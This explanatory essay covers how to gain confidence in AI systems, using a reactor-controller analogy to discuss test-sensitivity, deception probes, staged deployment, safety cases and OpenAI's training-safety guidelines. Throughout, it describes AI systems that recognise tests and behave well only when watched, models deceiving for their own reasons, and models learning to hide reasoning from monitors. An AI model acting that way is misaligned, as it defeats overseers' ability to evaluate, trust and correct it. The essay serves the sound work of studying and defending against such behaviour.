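Suppose our controller ran on a neural network, and an inspection would wrongly flag 1% of sound networks and miss 5% of test-sensitive ones. A clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 0.99/0.05, or about 20, in favor of soundness. It would lower the probability of test-sensitivity from 5.9% to about 0.3%, which no number of further passes could do.

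The 5% is a projection from observed cases. Researchers learn which activity goes with deception from examples in which they already know that the model is deceiving, often because they told it to. They then expect the same activity in a model that deceives for reasons of its own. As in Goodman's riddle, the examples fit "signals deception" and "signals deception on request" equally well. If the probe missed half of the unrequested cases, a clean result would have a ratio of only about 2, and the probability of test-sensitivity would still be about 3%. The method that Anthropic used to find unstated recognition of tests also relies on projection from observed cases. Inspection is valuable mainly because it can fail in different ways from a test of behaviour, so a system that passes both has fewer ways left to be dangerous.

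### Real use, a little at a time

The test-sensitive controller misses every real demand, so a single one would expose it. The plant's owner can get this evidence at little risk by installing the controller while the relief valve is still in place. If the controller handles several demands months apart, that is also evidence against sticking contacts. The owner can then install it at ten plants, and remove other protections only later, if at all.

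OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such a sequence for its models. They first run in sealed-off environments with no live internet access, then do practical work for employees, and finally reach the public. Each advance requires a safety review. At the first stage, OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on a model's good intentions, so it relies more on confinement and monitoring, and has its strongest models try to break out.

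David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's launches, resigned over this way of learning. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* (2026), he argued that finding problems after release "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures may no longer be acceptable as the systems become more capable. He wants companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, where several safeguards stand between one person's error and a catastrophe.

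Under Laplace's rule, a system that has met 100 real demands without a failure has about a 0.1% chance of reaching 100,000 without one. This holds whether the company increases exposure in one jump or doubles it ten times. Expanding in stages lets the company stop after the first failure, when fewer people depend on the system, but does not by itself make the system safer. The chance to stop is very valuable if the company survives the failure and does stop. To expect no failure at all, the company would need some other reason, such as a proof, to assign a substantial prior probability to the system having no faults.

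The owner also learns little from stages about an object that waits for higher stakes. The bookkeeper would have passed every stage up to the £60,000. Each increase in an AI system's powers gives it new opportunities, so its good conduct at the previous stage is strongest as evidence against faults that would also have appeared then.

### Safety cases

A safety case combines all this evidence. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have historically used such cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the idea to the most advanced models, takes "safe enough" to mean that a system does not pose unacceptable risk.

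A common form has three layers: claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. The top claim for the controller could be that it will miss at most one demand in 1,000 at this plant over the next year. It would follow from five smaller claims:

- The program meets its specification.
- The specification matches what the reactor needs.
- The gauge and relay work.
- The tests resemble the plant's demands in every way that matters.
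- Nobody will change the controller during the year.

A proof supports the first, and a lock on the program's memory helps support the last. The last is much harder to support for many AI products because, as Lee and colleagues note, they often run on a model that another company can update without notice.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a stricter version called Assurance 2.0. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) assesses confidence in four ways: whether the argument is logically sound, how probable its claims are, whether it survives attempts to refute it, and what risks remain. The steps inside the argument should be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the top claim must be true. The case still depends on induction, but the inductive assumptions move out of the reasoning and into the claims at the bottom, where a reviewer can look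 for them.

It also shows how doubt accumulates. If each of the five claims has a 2% chance of being false, the probability of the top claim could be as low as 90%. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) proposes a systematic method for calculating such figures from how an argument divides its claims.

At the bottom level, *Assurance 2.0* (2020) requires evidence to pass a threshold on a measure of confirmation. Such measures reflect how well the evidence distinguishes between a claim and its denial, not how probable the claim already was.

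John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed one such measure in 1952. If a is the probability of the evidence when the claim is true, and b its probability when the claim is false, the measure is

(a − b) / (a + b)

The measure runs from −1 (the evidence refutes the claim) through 0 (the evidence is irrelevant) to 1 (the evidence proves the claim). It ranks evidence in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

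We can calculate it for "the controller is sound", using the priors of 80% for a sound controller, 15% for a plain fault that causes one miss in 100 demands, and 5% for test-sensitivity. A sound controller is certain to pass, so a is 1. If the controller is not sound, there is a 75% chance that it has the plain fault and will almost certainly fail at least one of the 1,000 tests, and a 25% chance that it is test-sensitive and will pass them all. So b is about 0.25 and the measure is 0.75/1.25, or 0.60.

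| Evidence | Probability if not sound | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 passes | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| 100 passes | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 passes | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 1,000,000 passes | 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 passes and one real demand handled | 0.00003 | 0.9999 |

With a threshold of 0.9, no number of tests would be enough, but a single real demand handled correctly would be. This assumes that a test-sensitive controller misses every real demand. If it missed only half, that single demand would raise the measure to just 0.78. The calculation also covers only the rivals that the assessor thought of, which is why Assurance 2.0 calls for a thorough search for defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt any part of the argument.

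*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this search to AI and distinguishes two kinds of defeater. Upholding an exploratory defeater leaves the part of the argument it attacks unsupported, while upholding an exact one shows that part to be false. "The test signals may lack the noise of the real plant" would plausibly be exploratory, and "this is not the relay they tested" would plausibly be exact.

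### What OpenAI asks for before training

Safety cases have usually covered systems that people were about to use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) applies them earlier. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model tries actions and a grader rewards the results. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

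Under the technical part of the guidelines, developers should repair training tasks that reward cheating, confine the model securely and monitor it for known kinds of misbehaviour. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026), they should also track whether models recognise tests and set levels of test recognition that would block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for how its reasoning looks might learn to hide information needed for monitoring. The guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the model's later use inside or outside the company.

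The rest concerns people. Bu Shuqing (2026), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, lists the main duties:

- Someone outside the training team writes a dissent that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and each of them can veto the run.
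- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new discovery could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the company puts into effect a plan to pause every affected run.
- After a serious incident, the company investigates the cause and publishes what it found.

The written dissent resembles Assurance 2.0's search for defeaters, and under the duty to pause, new evidence can overturn the case. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), called the guidelines a good list to aim for, but did not think that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries in particular about the habit of listing risks one by one. This seems right as a point about logic, because a claim that the developers have dealt with every risk on a list supports a claim of safety only with the further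 premise that the list is complete, and no amount of work on the listed risks supports that premise.

### The cost of being wrong

A safety case needs a threshold for how much evidence is enough, and neither logic nor Bayes' rule supplies one. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that the threshold must depend on how bad it would be to accept a hypothesis wrongly. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. People should want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

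Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists do not need to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. He pointed out that a scientist could not set the right threshold for acceptance, because the same hypothesis serves many purposes. People might use a vaccine on children or on animals, and a mistake about its purity would be far worse for children.

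Under this division of labour, the engineer reports that after 1,000 passes the controller has a 5.9% chance of missing the next real demand. For £2,000, the owner can rent a device that never fails to cover that demand. Renting is worthwhile if the expected loss from relying on the controller is more than £2,000.

| | Relief valve in place | Relief valve removed |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the controller misses | £10,000 (a ruined batch) | £50 million (an explosion) |
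| Expected loss at 5.9% | About £590 | About £2.9 million |
| Highest acceptable chance of a miss | 20% | 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000 |
| Decision | Use the controller | Rent the other device |

The engineer's report is the same in both columns. Even the clean inspection that lowered the probability of test-sensitivity to about 0.3% would leave it nearly 80 times too high for the plant without a relief valve. The example counts only the financial cost of an explosion, which makes the case for renting look weaker than it is.

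Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 5.9% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 5.9%, and so has again decided that the evidence was good enough. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of belief means accepting a hypothesis about it. He seems right, but a practical version of Rudner's worry remains. The 5.9% came from a prior of 5% for test-sensitivity. An engineer who chose 0.5%, and kept the prior for a sound controller at 80%, would report about 0.6%. If a miss cost £100,000, the highest acceptable chance would be 2%, and the two reports would lead to opposite decisions. How long an engineer should spend finding out which prior is better depends on the stakes. She can respect Jeffrey's division of labour by reporting both figures and what each assumes, but somebody still has to decide which rival hypotheses are worth including.

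### Acting on the worst plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues offer a formal rule for an AI system that must act while several theories of the world remain plausible. They start by observing that an evaluation guarantees nothing when it finds no bad behaviour. Their proposed guardrail calculates an upper limit on the probability of harm before each action, and blocks the action if that limit is too high.

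They illustrate it with a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the evidence. One member is right, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine members put the chance of harm from an action at 0.1% and the tenth puts it at 50%. The average is about 5%, which is far too low if the tenth member is right. Using the highest figure guarantees that the true probability is no greater than the estimate.

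The theories are usually not equally plausible, so the rule weighs them:

1. For each theory, multiply its posterior probability by the probability of harm it predicts for the action.
2. Pick the theory with the largest product.
3. Use that theory's own prediction of harm, without the weighting, as the limit.

For the controller, suppose that even a sound one misses one real demand in 1,000, because a gauge cable can work loose in the plant but never on the test bench. After 1,000 passes, the product is 0.94 × 0.001, or about 0.0009, for the sound theory and 0.059 × 1, or 0.059, for the test-sensitive theory. The second product is larger, and the test-sensitive theory predicts certain harm, so the limit is 100%. The rule therefore forbids relying on the controller even where a miss would only ruin a batch and the expected loss is small.

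Six passes in disguised tests change this, if the passes are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 2. The odds in favour of a sound controller rise from 16:1 to 1,024:1, which gives the sound theory the larger product and lowers the limit from 100% to 0.1%. That is below the average over the theories, which is about 0.2%, so the rule is not always more cautious than averaging.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the limit holds once there is enough evidence, but their theorem does not give the amount needed. It assumes that the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, that the true theory had a prior probability above zero, and that no two theories give all possible observations the same probabilities. They also derive limits for evidence that is not independent, but these limits hold only with a certain probability.

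A record of passed tests violates the assumption that theories differ in what they predict, because the sound and test-sensitive theories predict the same results on the test bench. If the engineer had begun with odds of 2,000 to 1 in favour of a sound controller, the rule would give a limit of 0.1% both before the first test and after the billionth, even if the controller were going to miss every real demand.
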